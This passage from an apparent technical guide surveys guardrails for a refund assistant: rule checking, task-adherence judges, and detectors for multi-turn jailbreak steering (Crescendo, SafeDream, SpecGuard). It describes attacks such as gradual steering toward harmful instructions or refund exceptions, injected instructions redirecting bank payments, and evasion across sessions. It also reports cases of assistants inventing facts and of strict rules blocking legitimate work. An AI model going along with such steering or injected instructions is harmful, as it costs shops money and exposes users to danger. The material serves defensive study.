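Many of the rules the language model extracted would have caused serious problems. The retail policy requires the assistant to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that perform the authentication, so no customer could have got past this step. Yu and colleagues' software checks for such defects by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their inputs. It repaired or rejected 29 of the 79 candidate airline rules and 7 of the 53 retail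 ones.

Other errors show up only in use. A telecom policy required the assistant to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The resulting rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time they make sense. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying old conversations in which the assistant had succeeded without the rules. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in those conversations. A shop with records of valid refunds could test its own rules the same way before turning them on.

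In LeanGuard, a language model drafts the rules and people correct them. Sankar and colleagues proved mathematically that the software applies the rules as written. It takes facts from the company's database and a log of earlier events, never from the assistant's claims. A customer's confirmation is valid once, and only for the exact action the customer saw. The team tested LeanGuard on τ²-bench with five Qwen models. After each refusal, the system sent the assistant the broken rule and a hint. The largest model, Qwen3.8-27B, then judged whether any completed tool call had broken the benchmark's full policy, including in its own conversations.

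| Model | Tasks completed, no checks | Tasks completed, LeanGuard | Conversations flagged, no checks | Conversations flagged, LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 48.9% | 45.3% | 14.4% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 68.3% | 72.7% | 15.4% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 83.8% | 82.4% | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.9% | 83.1% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.7% | 71.2% | 6.6% | 2.6% |
| All five | 72.7% | 70.9% | 9.7% | 6.5% |

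The overall drop in the task completion rate, from 72.7% to 70.9%, could be due to chance. When refusals came without an explanation, the rate fell to 68.9%, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance. Telling the assistant what went wrong therefore seems worthwhile, though only 9.1% of refused actions later succeeded even with an explanation.

LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls in two rounds of testing, one with hints and one without. The largest group, 572 calls, lacked authority, usually because the customer hadn't confirmed the change or didn't own the order or booking. Another 551 were invalid calls, such as attempts to use tools on the customer's own phone. In 411 calls the assistant had skipped a necessary step, such as looking up a booking before cancelling it. (One call can belong to several groups.)

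Most of the 1,702 calls probably wouldn't have changed anything, because they were failed or read-only requests. Without LeanGuard, the assistants made at least 33 forbidden changes, in 28 of 1,390 conversations (about 2%). That is still a lot for a shop that handles thousands of refunds.

Software can sometimes correct a bad request as well as refuse it. In a replay of the refusals, LeanGuard searched for small changes that would make each request acceptable. It found such a change for 88 of the 252 requests that had failed because of a wrong value, usually in about two milliseconds. In 64 of the 88, the correction was to send a refund to the original payment method.

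*FORGE*, described in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), also compiles policies into rules and checks them just before each action. Yu and colleagues report that it raised the success rate on six hand-picked τ²-bench tasks from 52 of 90 attempts to 88 of 90. These tasks are too few to show how well FORGE works in general.

Strict rules can also block legitimate work, for example by stopping a refund assistant from issuing refunds. In a second test, Sankar and colleagues gave assistants permission to read data but not to change it, then attacked them with malicious instructions. Direct attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time, down from 57.9%, but the assistants completed only 12.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 53.1%.

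### Asking a model whether the action fits the request

Suppose the customer had asked, "How much would I get back if I returned the jacket?" and the assistant had issued the $70 refund. All six checks would pass even though she hadn't requested a refund, because the amount is right, the order is hers and she is within the 30 days.

Microsoft's Task Adherence checks for this kind of mistake. The application sends it the conversation, descriptions of the tools and the planned tool call. A model judges whether the call fits, and the service returns true or false, with a reason if it detects a problem. In Microsoft's example, a customer asks how much data she has used this month and the assistant plans to change her data plan. Task Adherence flags the call, and the application can log it, block it or ask a person.

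The service would be less useful for the coffee machine, because the refund the assistant is about to issue matches the customer's request. *Keeping Agents on Track* (2025), a post by katelynrothney on Microsoft's blog, explains that the service also considers the developer's instructions, which could include the approval rule. However, the documented message format has roles only for the user, the assistant and tools, so a shop should test whether its rules affect the verdict. Even if they do, the model can only read about an approval in the conversation, where the customer can make one up.

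Microsoft's documentation gives no recall or false-positive rate for Task Adherence. According to the documentation, the interface is still in preview, accepts up to 100,000 characters and has been tested only in English. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) argues that such checks have a more basic weakness, because a model's verdict is probabilistic and an attacker may be able to manipulate the judging model as well as the assistant.

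Model-based checks also take longer. Yu and colleagues rebuilt PolicyGuard, a system in which a language model reads the whole conversation before each change, and ran it on 250 simulated airline conversations. It needed 347 extra model calls, and the average conversation took 74% longer. A shop could limit the extra calls and delay by checking amounts and dates in code and calling a model only for the last check, whether the customer asked for the refund.

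### Valid requests based on false information

Checks in code can give the wrong result if they receive incorrect facts. In *VeriGuard* (2025), the system verifies its policy code before use, but a language model then reads the conversation and fills in the values that the code checks. If the model enters "faulty" for a jacket that the customer simply doesn't like, the verified code will apply its rules as though the jacket were faulty.

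Models do invent facts when they act. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) collects situations that tend to cause this from six existing test environments, including τ-bench. It freezes each situation just before the risky decision, so that every model faces the same choice. In one case, the assistant had to send new passwords to two colleagues, first Mike and then Mark. It tried to switch to its chat with Mark, but the switch failed. The screen still showed the chat with Mike, but the assistant carried on as if the switch had worked and sent Mark's password to Mike.

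The benchmark counts an action as a hallucination if it conflicts with the instructions, with earlier events or with what the assistant can currently observe. The rate was 33.9% for GPT-4o, 29.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for Llama-3.1 70B. These models are old, and the situations were chosen because they cause trouble, so the rates don't show how often a shop's assistant would invent something. The rates are also uncertain because the language model used to judge the actions, o4-mini, matched human scores only about 76% of the time.

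Code can catch some invented values by comparing them with earlier tool results. One of AWS's example rules permits a bank transfer only to an account that a lookup returned within the past hour of the same session, so a transfer to an invented account number fails. At the shop, a similar rule would stop a refund on an invented order number. It couldn't check the reason for a return or the condition of the jacket, because the only record of those is what the customer said.

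Software also can't enforce rules that nobody has written down. Suppose a customer buys a coat every Friday and returns it every Monday with the receipt. A shop assistant would probably mention this to a manager, but the software will approve every refund until somebody adds a limit on repeated returns. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that strong guarantees at run time hold only if the policy is correct. The rules must also cover the part of the system where the harm occurs. In Sankar and colleagues' second test, attacks aimed at the assistant's replies still succeeded in 30.2% of customer service and travel conversations with LeanGuard, compared with 41.0% without it, because LeanGuard checks only tool calls.

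An action can also obey every rule even though the user never requested it. Yu and colleagues tested a banking assistant that received hidden instructions to send money to an attacker. Their rules permitted payments only to people whom the customer had named or had paid before. No payment reached the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 cases the assistant sent the money to somebody the customer had paid before, although the customer had not asked for the payment. Having the customer confirm each payment on a separate screen would probably have stopped these payments.

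The customer who missed the 30-day window has a similar way around the rules. The software enforces the limit whatever she says. But if the shop accepts faulty goods after 30 days, a few messages appealing for sympathy might lead the assistant to enter "faulty" as the reason for the return, and the refund would go through.

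## Detecting manipulation spread over many turns

A customer is using gradual steering to get an exception to a business rule when she appeals for sympathy until the assistant records her jacket as faulty. A user can also use it to get dangerous instructions by beginning with harmless questions and working towards them. The harmful-content filter would probably block those instructions if he asked for them in one message.

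In both cases, each message goes only a little further than the last, and later messages build on what the assistant has already said. For example, the customer who missed the 30-day window wrote, "Great, let's do it the way you suggested."

Steering a model over several turns can work very well. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026), which proposes its own defence, reports that people who spread their requests over several turns got past defences more than 70% of the time on HarmBench, while single-message attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against the same defences. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta and Masoudi (2026) tested an automated steering method called Crescendo on Llama 3.1 8B with 200 harmful goals. It succeeded in 149 cases, after about three user messages on average. The other 51 attempts stopped with a technical error, so they don't show that the model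 resisted. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

### Why checks on single messages miss it

Because Google Cloud's Model Armor keeps no conversation history, it can't connect "the way you suggested" with the suggestion, whatever its threshold.

Lakera's *Screening Agent Conversations* describes a commercial guardrail that screens only the last interaction, though some of its detectors use the earlier messages as context. Lakera argues that an alarm is most useful while the application can still act on it, before a tool runs or a reply reaches the user. If the guardrail screened the whole history every time, an old problem would set off the alarm again on each later call. This approach depends on the application having screened every earlier step when it happened. It suits attacks in which at least one step looks suspicious in context, but it may pass a series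 of steps that each seem acceptable.

Cost is another reason to check only the newest message, an option that AWS offers too. Suppose each turn has 300 tokens. Checking every turn once in a ten-turn conversation takes 3,000 tokens. Checking the whole conversation again after every turn takes

300 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 16,500 tokens,

or 5.5 times as many. For *n* turns of equal length the ratio is (*n* + 1)/2, so a 39-turn conversation would cost 20 times as much to check this way.

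### Adding up weak signals

A running sum is a cheap way to give a single-message check some memory. After each turn, the software adds the turn's risk score to a total and subtracts a baseline, roughly the score of an ordinary turn. If the total falls below zero, the software resets it to zero. With a baseline of 0.25, the total *G* after turn *t* is

*G*ₜ = max(0, *G*ₜ₋₁ + *r*ₜ − 0.25),

where *r*ₜ is the score of that turn. Suppose a filter flags single messages at 0.5, and the alarm level for the running sum is 0.6.

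| Turn | Risk score | Score minus 0.25 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.65 |

No single turn reaches 0.5, but the sum passes 0.6 at turn six. An average would miss this conversation because the mean score is 0.35. A user could also lower an average by adding harmless messages. The floor at zero limits this effect in the running sum. Without it, ten harmless turns scoring 0.05 each would leave the total at −2, and the user could take many suspicious steps before it climbed back to zero.

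Long legitimate conversations can also set off the alarm. Suppose a customer whose parcel got lost asks a dozen questions about returning it late. If the word "exception" keeps her scores at 0.30, each turn adds 0.05 to her total and the alarm goes off at turn twelve. Raising the baseline to 0.30 would keep her total at zero, but the conversation in the table would then reach only 0.40 by turn six. Even when harmless turns score below the baseline on average, a run of higher scores can pass the alarm level by chance. If that happens in 2% of ten-turn stretches, and the stretches are independent, it will happen in about 18% of 100-turn conversations.

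A running sum also fails when single turns carry no signal. If every message in a manipulation scores 0.20, the total stays at zero however long the conversation lasts. The sum adds nothing when single turns already score high. *HRGuard* (2026), a system for detecting manipulation in relationships, combines a threshold for single turns with a cumulative score that gives older turns less weight. Either one alone gave practically the same results as both together, because the attackers' individual messages already scored well above the thresholds. A running sum is therefore most useful for signals that are too weak to act on alone but stronger than those in ordinary conversation.

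### SafeDream and the next few turns

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate running sum. The system passes the conversation through Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and reads the model's activations just before it would reply. It reduces these to 69 numbers, five of which measure directions in the activations associated with refusing harmful requests. A small classifier turns the 69 numbers into a risk score *r*.

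SafeDream adds up log-odds, ln(*r*/(1 − *r*)), instead of the scores, which gives much more weight to near-certain evidence. With a baseline equivalent to a score of 0.25, the six turns in the table would add up to about 3.0, while a single turn with a score of 0.99 would add about 5.7.

When the total is close to the alarm level, a second small model predicts how the 69 numbers would change over three more turns. It makes eight predictions using messages from known attacks and eight using messages from harmless conversations. If the attack messages push the total much higher than the harmless ones do, the alarm goes off early.

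On XGuard-Train, a collection of about 30,000 steering conversations, SafeDream caught 88.7% of attacks and wrongly flagged 7.9% of harmless conversations. It raised the alarm an average of 1.11 turns before the first harmful reply. On two other collections, it wrongly flagged 6.6% and 8.0% of harmless conversations and raised the alarm 1.20 and 1.06 turns ahead. Guard models that judged each turn separately raised the alarm, on average, after the harmful reply.

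Yan and colleagues also tested SafeDream with parts removed. Without the running sum, recall rose to 93.8% and warnings came earlier, but the false-positive rate rose to 13.8%. The sum therefore mostly prevents false alarms, by delaying warnings until there is more evidence. Removing the predictions lowered recall to 75.4%.

The false-positive rates may be too optimistic. GPT-4o wrote a harmless conversation on the same topic as each attack, and the team replaced any that a safety classifier flagged. Matching the topics is a sensible way to stop the detector from learning topics instead of steering. But replacing flagged conversations removes harmless ones that look suspicious, which are the most likely to cause false alarms.

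The predictions run only when the total is close to the alarm level, and they take less than a tenth of a second. Most of the computation goes into running a 7-billion-parameter model over every conversation. The tests used Qwen2.5-7B as both this model and the assistant under attack, so they don't show how well its activations could be used to detect attacks on a different assistant.

### Reading the user's messages together

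A detector can also judge several turns at once. The easiest way is to join the whole conversation into one text and run an existing prompt-attack detector on it. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) tried this on 2,400 conversations, about half of them attacks. Its detector, a combination of models with no training on multi-turn conversations, reached an F1 of 0.704. Flagging every conversation would give about 0.67, so seeing the history doesn't help much if the detector hasn't been trained to recognize manipulation over many turns.

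In *Defensive M2S* ("multi-turn to single-turn"), Kim (2026) trained guard models for this task using a list of the user's messages, without the assistant's replies. This reduced the average input from 3,231 tokens to 173. Training took 169,000 tokens instead of 15.7 million, partly because nobody had to generate replies for the training conversations.

The table shows recall on SafeDialBench, a public collection of steering conversations.

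| Guard model | Full conversations | List with hyphens | List with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% |
| LlamaGuard | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% |

Replacing the hyphen in front of each message with a number cut Qwen3Guard's recall by 60 percentage points. This change doesn't affect the meaning of the conversation, so the model must have learned something about the format as well as about steering. Recall also depended on chance. With hyphens, Nemotron's recall ranged from 42.6% to 90.1% across three training runs that differed only in their random starting point.

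Kim measured false alarms only for LlamaGuard, on 93 harmless conversations. With the hyphenated list, it flagged one (1.1%), but the sample is so small that the true rate could be around 6%. Qwen3Guard's 93.8% is hard to judge without a false-alarm rate.

Removing the replies is a particular problem for the refund conversation, because the list would still contain "let's do it the way you suggested" but not the suggestion. Kim acknowledges that the replies may contain important evidence, such as signs that the assistant has started to comply.

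*An attention-aware GNN-based input defender against multiturn jailbreak on LLMs* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes G-Guard, which also uses only the user's messages but connects them in a graph. G-Guard extracts the people, things and ideas in each message and links them to it, so messages that mention the same thing are connected through it. A neural network designed for graphs then classifies the newest message together with whatever it connects to, so a dangerous subject from turn two can affect the classification of a vague question in turn six.

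G-Guard also searches a database for the labelled single question most similar to the conversation and adds it to the graph as a hint. On conversations built from JailbreakBench, accuracy was 76% with the hint and 53% without it, when guessing would give 50%. The labelled questions came from the same sources as the test conversations, so the hints may be less useful against a new attack.

On the same conversations, G-Guard had a recall of 79% and a precision of 75%. Half of the cases were harmless, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 26% of the harmless cases. On conversations from ChatGPT, its recall was 96% and its precision 100%. Every new message requires extraction and a database search. The system drops the less relevant parts of the graph to keep long conversations fast, and Huang and colleagues warn that this could remove evidence when a user spreads an attack over many turns.

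### Rules about the order of events

Instead of learning what steering looks like, software can check for forbidden sequences. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, wrote ten such rules. Four concern a single exchange, and six concern two exchanges in a row. One of the six has roughly this form:

F(harmful goal ∧ X(request to continue ∧ detailed help)).

F means "at some turn" and X means "in the next turn". The conversation breaks the rule if the user states a harmful goal, then asks the assistant to continue, and the assistant replies with specific help instead of refusing. A user's message can't break a rule by itself, because every violation also requires a helpful reply from the assistant.

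To apply the rules, SpecGuard first detects events such as "request to continue" using 52 text patterns in English and Chinese. It combines the matches into 15 basic facts about the conversation. A fact can record that an earlier turn set the goal, so the steps can span more than two turns. For each two-turn rule, the software stores only whether the previous turn completed the first half.

The software checks each reply against the rules before releasing it. If a reply would complete a forbidden sequence, the application can block it or send it to a person, along with the rule and the passages that triggered it. A team can therefore see exactly why a false alarm happened, which is much harder with a neural network.

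| Test | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 98.4% | 2.8% |
| SafeDialBench, English | 96.9% | 10.7% |
| SafeMTData | 90.7% | 3.6% |

Four guard models that judged each exchange separately caught between 6% and 63% of the same attacks. SpecGuard doesn't need a language model or a graphics chip, and it averaged 13.8 milliseconds per turn on an Apple M4 processor.

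The six two-turn rules account for only part of this result. On the English SafeDialBench conversations, they caught 172 attacks that the four single-exchange rules missed and added 14 false alarms, raising F1 from 0.899 to 0.942. The single-exchange rules were already quite accurate, perhaps because they combine the user's message with the reply, and at least one of them also uses the history. Much of the evidence of steering seems to be in what the assistant agrees to.

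Li and colleagues prove that the software applies its rules correctly, but, as with Automated Reasoning checks, the proof doesn't cover the translation from ordinary language. If no pattern matches the wording of a user's request, the software has nothing to apply its rules to.

### Stopping the reply that completes the harm

A user may ask five questions whose answers are harmless individually but become dangerous together once the fifth is given. TurnGate, a trained monitor, looks for that turn. According to *Cognitive Firewall*, it reads the history together with the assistant's proposed reply and blocks the first reply that would enable harm. The first four answers can go through, so a student with an innocent interest in the subject gets most of what she wants. TurnGate must recognise when the answers combine into something usable, but it doesn't have to guess her intentions from her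 opening question. Li and colleagues describe TurnGate's goal in similar terms but leave it out of their comparisons, so their results don't show how its recall or false-positive rate compares with SpecGuard's.

*THRD* (2026) uses one component to judge the whole conversation history and another to judge each reply after the user has received it. The verdict on a reply takes effect only from the next turn. The reasoning is that one slightly too helpful answer rarely does serious harm but suggests that the conversation is going in the wrong direction. This delay may be acceptable for text, but a verdict that arrives after the system has issued a refund is too late to stop it.

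### Why the results can't be ranked

| Detector | Input | Recall | False-positive rate | Main running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive M2S with Qwen3Guard | User's messages | 93.8% | No figure | 173 tokens per conversation |
| G-Guard, JailbreakBench | User's messages | 79% | about 26% (calculated) | Extraction and a search per message |
| SpecGuard, SafeMTData | Messages and replies | 90.7% | 3.6% | 13.8 milliseconds per turn |
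| SafeDream, XGuard-Train | Activations of a 7B model | 88.7% | 7.9% | One pass through the model per turn |

These figures come from different tests, and even tests with the same name can differ. Two of the teams tested WildGuard, a guard model that judges one turn at a time, on SafeDialBench. Yan and colleagues report that it wrongly flagged 17.7% of harmless conversations, while Li and colleagues report about 1%. Yan and colleagues replaced the benchmark's harmless conversations with their own, which may explain most of the gap. A detector with a false-positive rate of 7% in one of these tests could have a very different rate in the other.

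### Real conversations and the gradient test

Sheta and Masoudi measured how much the choice of harmless conversations matters. They took GradSafe, a detector that had worked well on single prompts, and tested it on whole dialogues.

GradSafe detects harmful requests using gradients, which describe how small changes to a model's parameters would make a given reply more or less likely. It pairs the user's text with a compliant opening, "Sure", and computes the gradient for that reply. For plainly harmful requests, the gradients of certain parameters tend to point in the same direction, so GradSafe scores new text by the cosine similarity between its gradient and that direction. Each check takes one backward pass through the model and generates no text, but it needs access to the model's parameters.

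To score a conversation, the team ran the detector on a window of the latest user messages after every turn and kept the highest score. The attacks were 537 conversations that people wrote to get past a model's safeguards. With a three-message window, the detector reached an AUC of 0.98 (0.5 is chance) against 183 harmless conversations that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote on subjects such as cooking and travel. The AUC fell to 0.76 against 2,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots.

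The effect on the threshold was worse. The threshold that wrongly flagged 8.7% of the invented conversations flagged 90.9% of the real ones, so a business that tuned its detector on invented conversations could block nearly all its users.

The invented conversations were mostly two turns long, while the real ones matched the attacks in length, so length may explain part of the drop. WildChat also contains some genuine attempts to break a model's rules, so a few of the conversations counted as false alarms may have been flagged correctly. Neither effect seems likely to account for a jump from 9% to 91%.

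More context made this detector worse:

| Messages per score | AUC, human-written attacks | AUC, successful Crescendo attacks |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Three | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| All of them | 0.74 | 0.32 |

Sheta and Masoudi think that harmless messages dilute the signal from a harmful one. Their best setting, which checked one message at a time, caught about 51% of the human-written attacks when they allowed it to flag 10% of real conversations.

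Scoring one message at a time was no better than guessing on the automated attacks. An AUC of 0.31 means the attacks usually scored lower than ordinary conversations. This is the running sum's second weakness in real data, since adding up such scores would make honest users look more suspicious than attackers. The harmful text was mostly in the assistant's replies, which the detector doesn't read, and ordinary people often write about upsetting or sensitive things.

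When the team repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B, the AUC was between 0.55 and 0.59. Reading all the messages together worked best, so the dilution explanation doesn't hold for every model. The team also tried three changes to the method, including subtracting the signal from the surrounding conversation, but none beat the original.

### New steering methods and long conversations

Sheta and Masoudi's detector failed on a new kind of attack, even though nobody had designed the attack to evade it. LlamaGuard's detection rate also dropped in Kim's study: after training on lists of user messages, it caught 98% of attacks in a small test set but only about 24% on SafeDialBench, which covers seven kinds of steering. Huang and colleagues generated all their attacks with a single method and say that G-Guard's performance on unfamiliar ones is uncertain.

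SpecGuard offers the best evidence of transfer. Li and colleagues set its rules before the evaluation and used the same ones for both languages and all the test sets. But they drew on published research on steering to write the rules, and the test attacks come from the same field. None of these studies tested an attacker who knew how the detector worked and adapted to it. Kim notes this as a limitation, and Sheta and Masoudi left such attackers out of their study.

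Long harmless conversations have received even less attention. The conversations in Li and colleagues' tests averaged fewer than five turns, and those in XGuard-Train averaged about five. SpecGuard was no less accurate on conversations with five or more turns than on shorter ones, but that is weak evidence about a support chat with 40. G-Guard's recall fell slightly between five and ten turns. For the gradient detector on Llama 3.1 8B, combining all the messages worked particularly badly in conversations with seven or more user messages, with an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.86 for scoring one message at a time.

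If 20 of a shop's next 10,000 conversations involved steering, SpecGuard would catch about 18 of them and flag about 360 harmless ones, based on its rates on SafeMTData. SafeDream would also catch about 18 but flag nearly 800 harmless ones, based on its rates on XGuard-Train. The real numbers could be much higher or lower, given what happened to the gradient detector's threshold. Sheta and Masoudi advise setting thresholds on a deployment's own traffic and adjusting them for conversation length.

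### Pressure for an exception

The detectors in the table and the gradient detector were all tested on attempts to steer a model towards harmful content. A customer who wants a late refund has no harmful goal for SpecGuard's rules to match, and her requests don't resemble the attacks that the other detectors were trained on. Their recall figures are therefore almost no evidence of whether they would catch her.

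Lakera's check on tool calls would probably pass her refund too. It flags a call only if the action is dangerous, such as leaking data or destroying a system, and nothing in the user's or developer's messages justifies it. As with Microsoft's Task Adherence, the customer's request for the refund counts as justification. This design is reasonable against instructions hidden in a document, where the user is the victim, but it offers little protection when the user applies the pressure.

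It is also hard to say when her persistence becomes manipulation. Asking whether the shop makes exceptions is legitimate, and so is mentioning an illness. The assistant makes the mistake when it offers an exception that the policy doesn't allow, so a check could concentrate on the assistant's replies. A guard model given the shop's three rules might flag the first suggestion of an exception, several turns before the customer accepts it. That would also remove the suggestion that her later messages depend on.

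Rules about the order of events could help with changing stories. Li and colleagues suggest that other developers could adapt their method, though they tested it only on harmful content. The shop might write a rule that sends a refund request to a member of staff if two things happen in order:

1. The assistant refuses the refund because the customer is too late.
2. The customer later gives a different reason for the return, such as a fault, without new evidence.

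The rule would catch the customer who switches from "I was ill" to "the jacket is faulty". It would also catch an honest customer who mentions the broken zip only after hearing that she is too late. A person should quickly review her request instead of the system refusing it. The limits in the refund function would stop any late refund where the customer hadn't claimed a fault, even if both checks missed it.

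A customer can also close the chat and try again the next day. *Magnet* (2026) notes that detectors for multi-turn attacks discard their data when a session ends, so someone can spread an attack over several sessions or accounts. Magnet instead tracks what a user has obtained across sessions, based on the assistant's outputs and the effects of its tool calls. The shop could similarly store each refusal with the order. If the customer returns the next day and says for the first time that the jacket is faulty, the new conversation looks normal, but the order record shows that the assistant refused her request the day before because it was late.

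## Combining the checks in one system

Storing earlier refusals with the order does not prevent an invented return window or an essay on the First World War. The shop needs several checks with different inputs to prevent all four failures. It will probably have to build some of them itself, because none of the three platforms has a finished check for every failure.

### What each platform covers

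The table shows the optional checks in the documentation for Foundry (June 2026), Google Cloud (October) and AWS (July to November). All are off until a developer configures them.

| Failure | Amazon Bedrock | Microsoft Foundry | Google Cloud Model Armor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Contextual grounding check. Full release. Covers an agent's replies. | Groundedness. Preview. Covers models but not agents. | No filter listed. Check Grounding is a separate service. |
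| Off-topic answer | Denied topics. Full release. Covers messages and replies. | No topic filter listed. | No topic filter listed, though one example mentions custom topics. |
| Broken business rule | Automated Reasoning checks for replies, Policy in AgentCore for an agent's tool calls. Full release. | Task Adherence. Preview. Covers models and agents. | No filter listed. |
| Gradual steering | Prompt-attack check that uses earlier turns. Preview for selected customers. | No check listed. | No check listed. The product keeps no conversation history. |

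The refund assistant can call tools, so Foundry treats it as an agent. Developers can assign an agent a guardrail with a groundedness control, but the control has no effect. A shop that starts with a plain chatbot and later gives it a refund tool could lose its hallucination check just as mistakes become more expensive. Microsoft also offers groundedness detection as a separate service, which the shop can call from its own code.

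Bedrock has a similar gap. In 2024, AWS let developers attach the grounding check to Bedrock Agents, its agent service then. Barking Iguana, a personal blog, reports that AWS closed that service to new customers on 30 July 2026 and that new agents go to AgentCore. A guardrail in AgentCore still checks the model's text, but the gateway's guardrails for tool traffic cover only harmful content, prompt attacks and sensitive information. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* lists the same three checks for the scoring interface, which developers can call at any step. Developers can therefore run these three checks at almost any step of an agent's work, but none of them covers any of the four failures.

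Google Cloud can also screen traffic between agents and their tools by attaching Model Armor to a load balancer (the software that distributes network requests). The filters then run in more places, but this adds no filter for facts, scope or rules.

Some configurations look more protective than they are. Microsoft runs a hosted agent with no content safety guardrail if its definition leaves out the guardrail setting. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the command that turns on Model Armor for a whole project sets it only to log violations unless the developer also selects blocking. In Foundry's guided setup for agents, Microsoft asks about the agent's users, data, tools and actions, and adds Task Adherence if the agent can do something consequential, such as change a record. But it doesn't ask which subjects the agent may discuss or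 how large a refund it may issue.

### Where each check goes

For the refund assistant, the checks could go in this order:

| Point in the conversation | Check | What the check must receive |
|---|---|---|
| A message arrives | Standard filters and scope check | The message, the system prompt and the last two or three turns |
| The search returns documents | Whether they can answer the question | The question and the retrieved passages |
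| The assistant requests a refund | Refund rules in code | The tool call, the order record, earlier refunds and any staff approval |
| The assistant requests a refund | Whether the customer asked for it | The conversation and the tool call |
| The assistant requests a refund or drafts a reply | Steering check | The conversation and any earlier refusals on the order |
| The assistant drafts a reply | Grounding check | The reply, the question, the policy page, the order record and the refund function's result |
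| The assistant drafts a reply | Automated Reasoning check | The question, the reply and the formal rules |

The refund function's result is easy to leave out of the grounding source. Suppose the payment service rejects a $70 refund, but the assistant writes, "I've refunded $70 to your card." The policy page doesn't mention this customer's refund, so a check against that page alone would mark the sentence unsupported even if the refund had gone through. With the function's result in the source, the check can distinguish a true confirmation from a false one.

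On Microsoft Foundry, developers also have to mark which part of the prompt is a document before groundedness detection can use it. In the same chat interface, the harm filters check only the latest user message by default, even when the application sends the model the whole conversation.

Some checks can run without delaying the customer. The system must finish checking the refund rules before any money moves, but it can run the scope check while the model drafts its reply. The customer then waits for the scope check only if it takes longer than the draft. If 2% of messages are off-topic, the shop discards one draft in fifty. The assistant should still hold any tool call until the scope check has finished.

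### Responding to a flag

Blocking suits a flagged essay request or a refund above the limit, since rewording can't make either acceptable. For its scoring interface, AWS also suggests retrying or sending the case to a person. The assistant can ask the customer a question, too.

Regenerating the answer suits a hallucination when the correct fact is in the source. The application sends the model the flagged sentence and the policy page, and the second draft should give the 30-day window. It works badly when the source lacks the answer. Suppose every draft is false and the check catches 90% of false drafts, independently each time. The chance that at least one draft gets through in *k* attempts is

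1 − 0.9^*k*,

which is 10% for one attempt, 19% for two and 41% for five. An application that retries until the check passes is, in effect, searching for a false answer that the check can't detect. One retry is probably enough before the assistant admits that it doesn't know.

The assistant can ask the customer for a missing fact when she has no reason to misstate it, such as which of two jackets she means. But it has to confirm staff approval from the shop's records. It should pass the case to a member of staff when a customer reports a fault only after a refusal, or when two policy pages contradict each other. The staff member needs the order record and the reason for the flag, because the chat alone would give them only the same one-sided account that the assistant had.

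For agents, Microsoft Foundry can only flag and block. It can flag without blocking only for models. A shop that wants its agent to retry or bring in a person has to write that logic around the block or call the separate service.

### When a check doesn't finish in time

If a check breaks, the application can let the text through unchecked (failing open) or withhold it (failing closed). Two of the platforms fail open for model requests. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filters are down or too slow, the request completes without them and returns the usual success code. The only sign is an error message in the filter results. Google Cloud skips Model Armor and continues if the service is unreachable or has an internal error.

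If a log records only blocked replies, there is no way to tell which of the other replies passed the check and which were never checked. *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide from the testing-tool company Promptfoo, therefore recommends counting skipped checks separately from clean results.

For ordinary answers, failing open (sending the reply when a check is unavailable) may do little harm. If a check is unavailable for 0.1% of 10,000 replies, ten go out unchecked. If 1% of replies are bad, those ten add about 0.1 bad replies on average, while a working check with 90% recall would miss about ten of the 100 bad replies. This assumes that failures are random. If long messages cause the time-outs, a customer could avoid the check with a long message. Refunds should fail closed (wait until the check is available), because a customer can wait an hour for $450 more easily than the shop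 can get it back.

### Answers that appear before the check ends

When an assistant streams its replies, developers have to choose between delaying the text and risking that users see something false. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default mode that holds back each chunk of text until the guardrail has scanned it, and an asynchronous mode that displays the text immediately and scans it in the background.

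Microsoft has the same two modes. In *Content streaming*, it guarantees that the warning in asynchronous mode arrives within about 1,000 characters of the violation. "You can return it within 90 days of purchase" is about 45 characters long, so a customer could read the false promise and more than 900 further characters before the reply stopped. Microsoft recommends that applications remove text already displayed, but that doesn't help if the customer has read it and closed the window.

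Scanning each chunk before displaying it isn't enough, because some verdicts depend on the whole reply. "You can return it within 30 days" is misleading by itself but correct if the next sentence mentions the receipt. Checks for completeness and business rules therefore need the finished text. Most of a refund assistant's replies are only a few sentences long, so the simplest solution is to hold each reply until every check has finished.

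Platform limits complicate this choice. Microsoft supports its built-in groundedness check only for streamed replies, and only in four regions. Promptfoo describes Google's built-in Model Armor integration as non-streaming only. A shop on Foundry that holds back its replies would have to stream them to its own server first or use the separate groundedness service.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose the shop runs five checks on every turn, and each wrongly flags 1% of good turns. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one check flags a good turn is

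1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%.

A good conversation of 20 turns has 100 chances of a false alarm, so the share with at least one is
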